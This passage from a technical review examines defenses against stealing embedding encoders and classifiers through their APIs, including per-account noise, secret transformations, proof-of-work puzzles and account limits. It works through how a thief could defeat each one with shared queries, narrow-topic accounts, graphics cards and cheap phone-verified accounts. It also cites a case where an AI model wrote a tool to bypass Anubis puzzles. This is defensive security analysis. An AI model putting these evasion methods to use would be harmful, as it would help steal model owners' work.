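Dubiński and colleagues also state that with ten accounts, remapping leaves no usable data. This follows from their choice of numbers. Suppose *N* accounts send *Q* queries each, and *m* of them are the same in every account. The first account contributes *Q* different inputs and each of the others adds *Q* − *m*, so the thief has

$$Q+(N-1)(Q-m)$$

different inputs to train on. If the total *NQ* stays at 100,000, ten accounts send 10,000 queries each. With *m* = 10,000, every query is shared, and nine accounts add nothing. Even then the thief still has the 10,000 shared images themselves.

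He can use fewer shared queries, and he can send more than 100,000 queries in total. The table applies the formula to ten accounts.

| Shared queries *m* | 10,000 queries per account | 50,000 queries per account |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 410,000 |
| 4,100 | 63,100 | 463,100 |
| 2,049 | 81,559 | 481,559 |
| 400 | 96,400 | 496,400 |

With 2,049 shared queries, the thief keeps about 82% of his 100,000 queries. As long as *Q* is larger than *m*, every further account adds *Q* − *m* inputs, so remapping does not limit the number of accounts he can use. He loses *m* queries on each further account, on top of whatever it costs to open one. A service can make this loss matter by limiting the number of queries per account. With a limit of 2,500, a thief who needed 2,049 shared queries would lose 82% of each additional account's queries, but the limit would also shut out most customers.

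### Accounts that each stay on one topic

The tests did not include the attack that the per-user transformations are meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues describe a thief who gives each account inputs from a narrow part of the space, so that no account appears to explore broadly. But in all their runs with several accounts, every account sent ImageNet photographs. Each account therefore explored broadly and received growing noise, which is the least favorable way for the thief to split the work. If the thief instead sent clothing through one account, house numbers through another and dogs through a third, the first two accounts would stay below 30% coverage and get almost no noise.

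They do consider how such a thief could arrange his shared queries:

- One main account sends samples of every other account's topic.
- The accounts form a chain, and each one sends its own topic and a sample of its neighbor's.
- Every account sends its own topic and a common set of inputs.

They argue that the main account's coverage rises with every topic it samples, so its outputs become noisy. Whether this matters depends on the size of the samples. If 300 shared queries per topic are enough, as the results of Nouyep and colleagues suggest for text, sampling ten topics takes 3,000 queries. Even if these were evenly spread, they would fill only 52% of the buckets, and σ would be about 0.008 under the SimSiam settings. Real photographs fill the buckets far more slowly. Each map also has to work only for its own account's topic, so the unevenness of narrow data does little harm.

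Dubiński and colleagues argue against the chain on the grounds that the number of remappings grows super-exponentially with the number of accounts, but they offer no derivation. A chain of *N* accounts needs *N* − 1 maps, one for each link, so ten accounts need nine. Mapping every pair of the ten would take 45. The number of possible orders for the chain does grow super-exponentially, reaching 3,628,800 for ten accounts, but the thief needs only one of them.

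In the chain, the link between the first two accounts has to carry the data of all the accounts behind it. If the thief fitted that link on pictures of dogs, it may fail on house numbers from further down the chain, for the reason given in Kurilenko's proof. The errors of successive links also add up. The common set avoids both problems because it connects each account directly to the first, but the set has to be varied enough to cover every topic. A common set of 2,049 inputs would fill 39% of the buckets if the inputs were evenly spread, and σ at that level is only about 0.0009.

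So the thief has at least one way to undo the transformations with few shared queries, which is to use a main account. No one seems to have tested this against B4B, and the figure of a few hundred pairs per topic comes from text encoders, so images could require more.

### Aligning accounts without shared queries

Researchers have also aligned embedding spaces without any pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks called vec2vec to translate between two text encoders, using two sets of a million texts each with no text in common. They trained the networks to produce translations that another network could not distinguish from real embeddings of the target encoder, and to recover the original vector when translating there and back. On new texts of the same kind, the nearest neighbor of a translated vector among 8,192 candidates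 was the right one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders.

Dar achieved similar or better results with a linear map and far less computation. The method, mini-vec2vec, rests on the observation that different encoders place the same subjects at similar angles to one another:

1. It subtracts the average from each set of embeddings and scales every vector to length 1.
2. It sorts each set into 20 clusters and computes the cosine between every two cluster centers in a set.
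3. It pairs the clusters of one set with those of the other so that the two tables of cosines agree as closely as possible. It clusters and pairs 30 times, because single attempts are unreliable.
4. It describes every embedding by its cosines with the paired centers. For each embedding in the first set, it averages the 50 embeddings in the second set with the most similar descriptions.
5. It treats these as pairs, solves the Procrustes problem, and then repeats the matching and fitting with the improved map.

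With about 26,000 embeddings on each side, the method took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The method ranked the right vector first 96% to 100% of the time across 20 combinations of encoders. It occasionally failed for one pair of encoders, and even then got about 90% right.

Two accounts with different rotations should be an easier case than two different encoders. A rotation preserves cosines exactly, so the tables in step 3 would differ only because the accounts had sent different inputs. A general affine map changes the cosines, but the thief could first rescale each account's embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. If both accounts sent the same kind of data, the two sets of embeddings would then differ only by a rotation or reflection. But rescaling would amplify the noise in directions with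 little variation, so it would work less well in practice.

The weakness of this approach is that both sides need the same kind of data. Dar assumes that the texts behind the two sets come from the same distribution, and pairing the clusters makes no sense otherwise. If one account has sent only clothing and another only house numbers, the first has clusters for shirts and shoes and the second for digits. The method would still find the pairing with the best agreement, perhaps shirts with sevens, and return a wrong map without warning.

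Jha and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by training their translators on questions and Wikipedia passages and applying them to medical records. Accuracy fell from 84% to 1% for one pair of encoders and from 100% to 56% for another. It stayed at 100% only for a pair whose embeddings were already similar. Both sides still trained on the same kind of text in this test, whereas narrow accounts would have different kinds from the start.

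A thief who wants to avoid shared queries must therefore give his accounts varied data that is similar from one account to the next, which raises each account's coverage. He also needs a lot of it. When Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec with 50,000 embeddings from one of the encoders, accuracy was 81%, but with 10,000 it was 1%. Mini-vec2vec used fewer, 26,000 per side, but an account that sends 26,000 ImageNet photographs may already be close to the coverage at which B4B's noise starts to matter.

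Combining the two approaches looks more promising for him. Steps 2 and 3 only find about 20 landmarks common to both accounts. A few dozen shared queries would provide reliable landmarks directly, and the later steps could refine the map with the unshared queries. That would bring *m* far below 2,049 for accounts with similar data, though no one appears to have tried it against this defense.

### Making the maps harder to learn

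A company could respond by limiting how many answers share a transformation. Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the keys periodically for their access-control designs, where a trusted server could transform the stored documents again. An embedding service cannot transform old vectors again, because its customers hold them. If it drew a new rotation every 2,000 answers, a customer with 50,000 labeled pictures would receive embeddings in 25 incompatible spaces.

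The company could instead use several rotations, one for each region of the space, as SHARD does. Kurilenko measured how many known pairs an attacker needs to identify at least 90% of the documents. It took 32 pairs with one key and 8,192 with 256 keys, because the pairs were scattered over all the regions. But about 35 pairs inside a single region were always enough for that region. A narrow account occupies few regions, so a thief with narrow accounts would need pairs from only those few. The extra keys would add overhead to every search customers run.

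## What does proof of work add, and what does it cost an attacker?

Noise and secret transformations change the embeddings a customer receives, which can worsen an honest customer's search results. Proof of work leaves the embeddings exact, but the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before receiving them.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed using proof of work against junk mail in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, a 1992 cryptography conference paper. The sender's computer would do a small amount of work for every message, which is negligible for a letter to a friend but adds up for someone who writes to a million strangers.

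### The Hashcash puzzle

Most later systems use Hashcash, which Adam Back designed to fight spam and Bitcoin adopted for mining. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 256 binary digits that look random. The only known way to find a text whose hash starts with many zeros is to try one text after another.

1. The server sends a random string, called the challenge, and a number *k*.
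2. The client appends a suffix to the challenge and computes the hash of the result.
3. If the hash starts with *k* zeros, the client sends the suffix back. Otherwise it tries another suffix.
4. The server computes one hash to check the answer.

Ormandy's post *Anubis* gives a real example. Anubis is a program that websites put in front of their pages to slow down scrapers. It sent the challenge 5d737f0600ff2dd and required 16 zeros. A short program counted up from 0 and found in 0.017 seconds that the suffix 47224 works.

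Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the client needs 2ᵏ tries on average, or 65,536 for 16 zeros. One puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average. The variation averages out over thousands of puzzles, and the total work for 9,000 typically varies by about 1%.

Back's program counted zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each digit stands for four binary digits, so every extra zero multiplied the work by 16. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that five such zeros usually took under a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven up to 511 seconds. They switched to counting binary zeros, each of which only doubles the work, so that they could set a different amount of work for each account.

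### Estimating what an account has learned

Dziedzic and colleagues designed their scheme for classifiers. They base the amount of work required on differential privacy, a mathematical way to measure how much an answer reveals about any single training example. An answer has a low privacy cost if adding or removing one example would hardly change the probability of getting it.

To estimate this cost they use PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). The owner splits the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier, called a teacher, on each part. There were 50 teachers for CIFAR10 and 250 each for handwritten digits and house numbers. When a query arrives, the teachers vote on its class. Each training example influenced only one teacher, so if all 50 vote "cat", no single example could have changed the result. If the vote is 26 to 24, one example might have. The cost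 depends on the probability that a little random noise in the vote count would produce a different winner. Dziedzic and colleagues give this probability as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of votes for class *i*, *i*\* is the winning class, σ is the strength of the noise, and erfc is the complementary error function, which drops quickly toward zero. For CIFAR10, σ is 2. If the teachers split between two classes, the probability is 0.0002 for a vote of 30 to 20, 0.08 for 27 to 23, and 0.24 for 26 to 24.

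The teachers' votes only set the difficulty of the puzzle. The service adds no noise and returns the original classifier's answer. But it has to poll the teachers on every query, including those from honest customers, and this takes computing power. On a batch of 64 CIFAR10 pictures, computing the privacy cost raised the processing time from 0.25 to 1.03 seconds. With house numbers, the time rose from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds.

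### From privacy cost to zeros

The service converts the cost into a puzzle as follows:

1. It adds the privacy cost of the new queries to the account's running total.
2. It predicts the total that a typical customer would have after the same number of queries, using a linear model fitted to legitimate users.
3. It takes the absolute difference *x* between the two totals.
4. It sets the solving time to 1.0075ˣ.
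5. It converts this time into a number of zeros with a second linear model, which it has fitted to measured solving times.

Each account has its own running total, and a thief who opens several accounts still has to solve puzzles on each. The owner chooses the constant, and at 1.0075 the solving time doubles whenever the gap grows by about 93. If the result is in seconds, a puzzle takes 42 seconds at a gap of 500, 29 minutes at 1,000, and 36 days at 2,000.

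Because step 3 takes the absolute difference, an account that leaks less than a typical customer also gets harder puzzles. This happened in one test on handwritten digits, to an attacker who altered a small set of genuine pictures. The attacker leaked less in total than an ordinary user (2,422 compared with 2,576) but needed more time (91 seconds compared with 84).

### What the tests found

Dziedzic and colleagues compared an ordinary user, who sends pictures of the kind the classifier was trained on, with several attackers. Three of these attackers matter most here:

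- Knockoff sends pictures from a different dataset, such as CIFAR100 pictures to a CIFAR10 classifier.
- DataFree has no pictures at all. It trains a generator to invent images on which the copy and the original disagree.
- MixMatch has pictures of the right kind. It pays for labels for some of them and also trains on an equal number of unlabeled ones.

The times below cover querying and puzzles together. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

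| Data | Who queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Multiple | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 1.2 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 161 | 64.0% |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 174 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 1.2 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR10 | DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2.95 million s | 9 | 87.2% |
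| Handwritten digits | Knockoff | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 289 | 98.7% |
| Handwritten digits | DataFree | 2 million | 14,375 s | 276,904 s | 19 | 95.2% |
| House numbers | Knockoff | 24,000 | 833 s | 33,413 s | 40 | 92.5% |
| House numbers | DataFree | 2 million | 68,355 s | 330,769 s | 5 | 95.3% |

With proof of work, ordinary users wait at most 23% longer, while Knockoff attacks take 40 to 289 times as long. DataFree attacks take only 5 to 19 times as long, partly because sending millions of queries is already slow without puzzles.

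The defense does not stop MixMatch, the attack that makes the best copy of the CIFAR10 classifier. The puzzles delay it by only 31 seconds. The original classifier has 95.6% accuracy. In a further test with a different leakage measure, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 83.8% accuracy in 9 seconds, including the time spent on puzzles. The scheme measures how unfamiliar queries are, so it cannot single out MixMatch when an attacker with suitable images sends the same queries as a customer.

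The waiting time also doesn't reflect how much an attacker gains. At 9,000 queries each, a Knockoff attacker waits 131 times as long as the ordinary user, even though the ordinary user's answers would train a slightly better copy (65.7% against 64.0%).

The reported times also do not follow the formula. On CIFAR10, Knockoff's final privacy cost is 29,584 and the ordinary user's is 25,147. For that gap of 4,437, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or eight million years. Dziedzic and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a limit on the difficulty would account for it. As Knockoff went from 9,000 to 30,000 queries, its total time grew about 3.6 times, nearly in proportion, whereas an unlimited exponential would have grown much faster.

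The choice of leakage measure matters just as much. A variant called pkNN replaces the teachers' votes with the labels of the training examples closest to the query. With this measure and a larger constant in place of 1.0075, DataFree's time on CIFAR10 came to 2.29 × 10¹¹ seconds, about 7,300 years. An attacker's delay therefore depends more on the owner's settings than on the attack.

### One second per batch

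The ordinary user's delays are consistent with the service setting one puzzle of about a second for every thousand queries. The formula gives one second when the gap is zero. With puzzles, 10,000 queries took 10.3 seconds longer on handwritten digits, and 24,000 queries took 26.1 seconds longer on house numbers.

That is harmless for a customer indexing documents in bulk. But a search engine embeds each user's query as it comes in, so it would have to solve a puzzle for every search, adding at least a second to each one. The owner could reduce this delay by scaling the solving time to the batch size. Otherwise, a thief can also do less total work by sending larger batches.

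### The price in money

The lowest cloud price that Maleki, Sainz and colleagues found in October 2026 was 1.6 cents per hour for one processor core (*Beyond Identity Creation*, 2026). This is a spot price, for spare capacity that the cloud company can take back at any time. Such interruptions hardly matter to someone solving thousands of short puzzles. The table applies this price to all the time in the results above, assuming the client used one core. The last two columns show what the same number of queries would cost at embedding services, based on the prices Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai for images and Tamber and colleagues paid OpenAI for short texts.

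| Attack | Machine-hours | Cost of the time | Fee at Clarifai's price | Fee at OpenAI's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff, CIFAR10, 9,000 queries | 6.6 | $0.11 | $29 | $0.09 |
| Knockoff, CIFAR10, 30,000 queries | 24 | $0.38 | $96 | $0.30 |
| DataFree, house numbers, 2 million queries | 92 | $1.47 | $6,400 | $20 |
| DataFree, CIFAR10, 20 million queries | 820 | $13 | $64,000 | $202 |

The puzzles cost almost nothing compared with Clarifai's fees. Knockoff's puzzles cost slightly more than the queries at OpenAI's prices, so they would roughly double that very small bill.

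Tamber and colleagues' theft of a text encoder is a better test of whether puzzles could deter anyone. If each of their 8.7 million queries had required solving a puzzle as hard as Knockoff's on CIFAR10, at about 2.6 seconds each, the puzzles would have taken about 6,400 core-hours and added 102 dollars. The total cost, including training the surrogate, would have risen from 286 to 388 dollars, which is still trivial for anyone who wants a copy of a commercial encoder.

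The delay wouldn't stop a thief either. Different processors can try different suffixes of the same puzzle, and a thief can also solve many puzzles at once, although Dziedzic and colleagues describe Hashcash as difficult to parallelize. A thousand rented cores would finish those 6,400 hours of work in about 6.4 hours.

### Why faster hardware favors the thief

These costs assume that the thief solves puzzles on ordinary processors. Maleki and colleagues measured 6.1 million SHA-256 hashes per second on one processor core. They compare this with a published benchmark of 21 billion per second for an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, which is about 3,500 times as fast.

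The client in Dziedzic and colleagues' tests was slower than that core. It ran in Python and, judging by the solving times they report for five, six and seven hexadecimal zeros, computed at most about a million hashes per second. At that speed, Knockoff's delay of 23,773 seconds on CIFAR10 is about 24 billion hashes, which the graphics card could compute in just over a second. The card could solve DataFree's 2.6 million seconds of puzzles in about two minutes, and the puzzles for all of Tamber and colleagues' queries in about 18 minutes. The thief will probably have such a card anyway, because he needs one to train the surrogate.

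Raising the difficulty does not help, since it slows everyone by the same factor. To make a thief with one graphics card spend a second on each query, the service would have to set puzzles that each take a customer's processor core almost an hour.

Chips built for Bitcoin mining are faster still, about 65 million times as fast as a processor core by Maleki and colleagues' estimate. They compute only the double hash that Bitcoin uses, though, so a service can make them useless by choosing a different format. The thief might also pay nothing by using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers whose owners pay for the electricity. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to slow down automated visitors and marks proof of work as vulnerable to shortcuts because attackers can use graphics cards or botnets.

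Two other kinds of puzzle, memory-hard functions and verifiable delay functions, would narrow the gap. A memory-hard function needs a large block of memory for every try, and a graphics card cannot supply that to thousands of tries at once. A verifiable delay function is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. For one such function, Maleki and colleagues put the fastest processor's advantage over a slow or typical one at 2 to 8 times, and a hypothetical custom chip's advantage at about 28 times.

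With delay functions, the 102 dollars in the example above would stay about the same even for a thief with a graphics card. Checking an answer takes 15 to 33 milliseconds, much longer than computing a single hash, though a service could manage one check per thousand queries. But a thief can still rent many cores and run a separate chain on each, so he pays only the going rate for processor time, which is low.

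### What happened on websites

Websites have tested proof of work against determined opponents on a much larger scale than researchers have. Anubis, for example, makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash puzzle before showing the page. By default, the browser must find a hash that starts with four hexadecimal zeros, and one solution is valid for seven days.

Anubis worked well at first. When GNOME, which develops a Linux desktop, put it in front of its code repository, only about 3.2% of requests got past it, Slashdot reported in March 2025. That August, Ormandy estimated how much computing a scraper would need to get past every site using Anubis, taking the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a rough count of those sites. A small virtual machine from Google's free tier could compute about two million hashes per second, so it would need about six minutes per week to get past all of them.

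Both results make sense if Anubis was stopping scrapers that could not solve the puzzle at all. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending twelve tools to decoy websites in early 2026. Anubis stopped all three simple download programs, which cannot run the JavaScript that computes the hashes. It let through all three tools that control a real browser and all six AI web agents. Passing such a puzzle depends on the visitor's software, and a thief who already writes programs to query an embedding service can easily write one to solve puzzles.

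By 2026, scrapers had adapted to proof of work. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) describes asking an AI model to read a mailing list behind Anubis. The model wrote a tool that solves the proof-of-work puzzles outside the browser. Zakaria roughly estimates that such a program computes 50 million hashes per second, compared with half a million for JavaScript in a browser.

This hundredfold gap has caused trouble at kernel.org, where Linux kernel developers publish their code. In August 2026 one of its administrators, Ryabitsev-Prime, reported that bots were solving puzzles with five hexadecimal zeros, and that with six, only extremely patient people could use the site. At Zakaria's speeds, six zeros take about 34 seconds in a browser and a third of a second in a dedicated program. Later that month Ryabitsev-Prime estimated that Anubis, together with some request analysis, was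 weeding out about 45% of requests, while roughly seven million a day still came from bots. Linuxiac's undated report *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* puts the share that Anubis blocks at about two thirds.

Some operators have plenty of computers to spare, as the scale of their traffic shows. In August 2026 Magnus Viernickel, who maintains the code repository for the main Haskell compiler, found that one type of scraper had used 1.4 million addresses in 225 countries in about a day. Many were home internet connections, which suggested botnets. Anubis had not given these scrapers a puzzle, because its filter capitalized their name differently.

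Iaso, the creator of Anubis, writes in the September 2026 post *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version lets administrators choose a harder puzzle based on argon2id, a memory-hard function.

An embedding service has two advantages over these websites, though neither makes processor time more expensive. Its customers have accounts, so the service can set a different difficulty for each one, whereas kernel.org had to choose a level that its slowest honest visitor could tolerate. Its customers also run programs on servers, so they can use the same fast solver as the thief.

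### From class labels to embeddings

The leakage measure does not work for an embedding service, because its teachers vote on classes and an encoder returns a vector instead. The pkNN variant needs labeled training examples, which an encoder trained on unlabeled data lacks. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried simpler measures, such as how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, but these need classes too.

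An owner could train several encoders on separate parts of the data and measure how much their embeddings of a query disagree. This would be expensive, and the owner would first have to align the encoders' embedding spaces. It would also tend to punish the wrong accounts, because the encoders would probably disagree most about inputs unlike their training data. For a general encoder, those inputs are more likely to come from a hospital sending X-rays than from a thief sending ordinary photographs.

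Coverage is the natural replacement, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test puzzles tied to it, and Dziedzic and colleagues tested puzzles only on image classifiers. The service would compare an account's marked buckets with the number a typical customer has marked after the same number of queries, and set the puzzle's difficulty by the difference. After 100,000 queries, the ImageNet thief fills 80% of the 4,096 buckets, while a customer with a narrow task fills less than 30%, a gap of about 2,050 buckets. The service would need to choose a new constant as the base, because a gap that size produces a puzzle that takes 52 days to solve with a base of 1.0075, but one minute with 1.002.

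A puzzle that takes a minute per query burdens a large honest customer far more than a thief. Even if all 100,000 of the thief's queries took a full minute, though the early ones would take less, the puzzles would use 1,667 core-hours and cost him 27 dollars. An honest company with equally broad data that embedded a billion passages would need ten thousand times as many queries. Its puzzles would use 16.7 million core-hours and cost about 267,000 dollars, on top of roughly 10,000 dollars for the embeddings. The company could solve the puzzles on graphics cards, but so could the thief. The company's users would also have to wait for a puzzle every time they searched.

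Unlike noise, a puzzle still gives correct embeddings to a customer that the service has wrongly flagged, and the customer notices the delay at once. But the thief gets correct embeddings too. Noise makes later answers useless to him, whereas with puzzles he can keep collecting correct training data as long as he does the computation. The work required per answer also stops increasing once the table stops filling, because the gap no longer grows.

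### Energy and waiting

Puzzles waste electricity by design. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the extra computation is small for ordinary users and that, for attackers, training the copy uses more energy than the puzzles do. The extra computation is small for their ordinary user, whose 9,000 queries took 34 seconds longer, but not for the company with a billion passages, whose puzzles would use about 170 megawatt-hours at ten watts per core. For websites, Zakaria estimates that ten million solved puzzles a day would use about 20 megawatt-hours and take about 230 person-years of visitors' waiting time each year.

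Proof of elapsed time avoids most of this waste by reserving the user's processor for a set time without making it compute. A graphics card cannot shorten the wait, so fast hardware gives the thief no advantage.

However, reserving a core for Knockoff's 6.6 hours still costs only about 11 cents, whether the core computes hashes or sits idle, assuming that processors with the special instructions this method needs rent for the same price. The proof is also worthless if one wait can count for many queries or accounts. Maleki and colleagues note that some systems called proof of elapsed time let a single long calculation serve many participants, so an embedding service would have to tie each wait to one account and one batch of queries.

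## How much does spreading queries over many accounts save an attacker?

Each account has its own bucket table, noise and running puzzle total, so an attacker who opens a second account starts from zero there. The saving can be calculated with simple algebra.

### Why a rising penalty rewards splitting

Suppose an account that has used an amount *x* of the service pays a penalty *f*(*x*), and that the penalty rises faster than linearly, so that the rate per unit of use, *f*(*x*)/*x*, grows with *x*. If a thief divides the same use evenly over *N* accounts, each of them pays a lower rate:

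$$\frac{f(x/N)}{x/N}<\frac{f(x)}{x}\quad\text{and therefore}\quad N\,f(x/N)<f(x)$$

In Dziedzic and colleagues' scheme, the next puzzle takes 1.0075ˣ seconds, where *x* is the gap between the information obtained through an account and what a typical customer would have obtained. For one account with a gap of 1,000, the puzzle takes about 1,760 seconds. For ten accounts with gaps of 100, the puzzles take 2.1 seconds each, or about 21 seconds in total.

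An account solves a puzzle with every batch of queries, so these last puzzles are only part of the total work. Suppose the attacker sends 100 batches, each adding 10 to the gap of the account that sends it.

| Accounts | Last puzzle on each account | All 100 puzzles together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,760 s | 24,400 s |
| 2 | 42 s | 1,140 s |
| 10 | 2.1 s | 154 s |
| 100 | 1.1 s | 108 s |

Adding a second account cuts the total time from almost seven hours to 19 minutes. More accounts cannot bring it below 100 seconds, because every puzzle takes at least one second.

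Spreading queries over many accounts could save an attacker most of the time spent on puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that it doesn't help, because he must still solve puzzles on each account, but those puzzles are easy. In their CIFAR10 test, the queries of an attacker who sent pictures from another dataset each leaked about 0.49 more than an ordinary user's, so the gap in leakage reaches 100 after about 200 queries. With 45 accounts, he could send all 9,000 queries and solve one puzzle of about two seconds on each account. That takes about 94 seconds in total, compared with the 23,773 seconds they measured for a single account.

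B4B adds more noise to an account's embeddings as its queries reach more buckets. Splitting queries over many accounts helps an attacker less if every account sends the same mixture, because coverage rises fastest at the start. A tenth of the ImageNet queries fills much more than a tenth as many buckets as the full set. An attacker can avoid this by giving each account its own topic. If ten accounts each reach a different 8% of the buckets, where one account would have reached 80%, the noise under the SimSiam settings falls from 1 to 0.000003.

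A company can't solve the problem of account splitting by choosing another penalty curve. If the penalty rose more slowly than linearly, for example with the square root of use, ten accounts would incur 3.2 times the total penalty of one account for the same use. But the heaviest explorer would then face the lowest penalty per query. Splitting makes no difference only when the penalty is proportional to use.

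### Charging for each query instead

Dziedzic and colleagues propose a way around this but leave it for future work. The service would set each puzzle's difficulty by how much that query alone leaks, ignoring the account's history. The work required could still rise exponentially with a query's leakage, but a thief would do the same total work through one account or a thousand.

The service would lose its memory of what the account has already learned, and the defense depends heavily on that memory. Dividing the total privacy costs that Dziedzic and colleagues report by the number of queries gives these averages:

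| Data | Ordinary user | MixMatch | Knockoff | DataFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| House numbers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR10 | 2.79 | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.57 |

On CIFAR10, a Knockoff query leaks only 18% more than an ordinary one. With the constant 1.0075, the puzzles for the two queries would differ by less than half a percent. In the running total, this small difference grows to 4,437 after 9,000 queries.

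The owner could raise the constant, but it would have to be about 11,400 to make a Knockoff query take a hundred times as long as an ordinary one. An honest customer's picture that leaked one unit more than average would then take 11,400 times as long as an average one. Such pictures are probably common, because a picture leaks almost nothing when the teachers' vote is unanimous and a lot when it is split.

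Coverage cannot distinguish an attacker from a legitimate user on a single query. Every embedding falls into exactly one bucket, so a hospital's first query and an attacker's first query each cover 1/4,096 of the space. If a service charged for coverage without tracking earlier queries, it would charge a flat fee per query, as embedding services already do.

Dziedzic and colleagues also mention that the service could set the proof-of-work difficulty by the total it has leaked to all its users. Splitting queries over many accounts would then not help an attacker, but every customer would have to do more work because of the attacker's queries. For an embedding service with thousands of customers, a shared bucket table would always be nearly full.

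### What another account costs

Splitting queries over many accounts helps an attacker only if the extra accounts are cheap. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from a 2014 study of phone-verified Google accounts.

| What the attacker buys | Price | Accounts it serves |
|---|---|---|
| a CAPTCHA solved by a person | $0.0007 | 1 |
| an email address | $0.005 | 1 |
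| a phone verification code | $0.14 | 1 |
| a SIM card | $0.14 to $0.42 | at least 5 |
| a finished, phone-verified account | $0.085 | 1 |

These prices are old, but recent prices for verification codes are similar. Between July 2024 and July 2025, a code cost an average of 26 cents for a US number and 10 cents for a British one.

The finished account costs less than a single code. Maleki and colleagues think this makes sense if sellers use one phone number for several accounts. They call the effect identity amortization, meaning that a group of accounts costs strictly less to supply when the accounts can share a resource than when each has its own. In the 2014 study, 58% of the abusive accounts were on phone numbers with five or more accounts.

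Let a resource cost *K* and serve up to *m* accounts, and let each account also have a cost *c* that it cannot share, such as the CAPTCHA. Then *g* accounts cost

$$g\,(K+c)\ \text{ separately, and}\quad K\left\lceil\frac{g}{m}\right\rceil+g\,c\ \text{ with sharing}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. At the prices above, 60 accounts with a code each cost $8.74. With twelve SIM cards they cost $2.02 or $5.38, depending on the price of a card. A service that assumes one number per account therefore overestimates the attacker's cost by a factor of 4.3 or 1.6.

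Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better than making verification more expensive. When SIM cards cost 42 cents, an honest customer buys one code and the attacker buys cards, so raising the price of codes affects only the customer. A 42-cent card is cheaper than 14-cent codes only from the fourth account on, so a limit of three accounts per number removes the attacker's saving, and a person with one account pays the same as before. If cards cost 14 cents, the limit has to be one. Maleki and colleagues don't count the burden on people who have good reasons for several accounts on one number.

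They also examined Tor, an anonymous browsing network that runs on volunteers' servers, called relays. In 2023, Tor raised the number of relays it accepts per internet address from two to eight. In their model, this made it 8% to 72% cheaper for an attacker to run a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden sites. The saving is largest when addresses are expensive compared with a relay's other costs.

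### Shared queries as a price of entry

When a service transforms outputs per user, an attacker has to send the same set of queries through every account, so the cost of these queries grows with the number of accounts. At Clarifai's price, a set of 2,049 queries costs $6.56 per account, so buying one SIM card for every five accounts, rather than one for each, lowers the total cost per account by less than 2%. At OpenAI's price for short texts, the same queries cost two cents per account, and sharing SIM cards in this way lowers the total by about two thirds.

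The cost of shared queries is a good one for a service to impose because customers with one account never pay it, whereas a higher sign-up price falls on everyone. For a cheap text service, though, it is too small to matter. Tamber and colleagues' theft took 8.7 million texts and cost $286, and shared queries would add little to that.

Suppose the service allows 50,000 queries per account before it degrades the answers, and the attacker uses 3,073 of them to align each account's rotation. The attacker then needs 186 accounts. The repeated alignment queries cost about $6, and signing up for the accounts costs about $50 at 27 cents each. The whole theft costs about $340, not counting payment cards.

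### Accounts that stay open

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named this problem and showed that a distributed system without a central authority cannot in general stop one party from presenting several identities. An embedding service is a central authority, because it decides who gets an account, so this result does not rule out a defense. But its authority helps only if it can establish that two applicants are different people or companies. A service that checks only an email address and a phone number is relying on the attacker having limited resources, much as a system without an authority would.

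Douceur also required that a resource test be given to all identities at the same time, because otherwise one computer can take the tests one after another. The puzzles in the proof-of-work defense have this weakness, since a thief's computer can solve them for each account in turn.

Sign-up costs have another problem, which is that the thief pays them once. If the service clears its bucket tables every month for the sake of its large customers, ten accounts kept for a year give him 120 fresh tables for the price of ten sign-ups. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues ask when the cost of keeping accounts grows with both their number *s* and the number of periods *T*. They call a cost bilinear with ratio *A* if

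$$C(s,T)\ \ge\ \frac{sT}{A}$$

where the unit is what an honest participant spends to keep one account active for one period. *A* is the attacker's advantage, for example from faster hardware. A cost can fail this test because the attacker pays once and reuses what he bought, as with a phone number, or because one payment covers many accounts. Hash puzzles pass the test, but *A* is in the thousands or millions, so the cost is negligible.

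Maleki and colleagues prove that four conditions together are enough to make the cost bilinear:

| Condition | What an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|
| Each piece of work counts for one account in one period. | He does the work once and uses it for all his accounts. |
| Nobody can start before the period begins. | He does the work far in advance on one processor. |
| All accounts have the same deadline. | One processor serves the accounts in turn. |
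| The work is a long chain of steps, and doing many chains together saves nothing. | If the work is only a digital signature, one processor core keeps about 80,000 accounts active in two seconds. |

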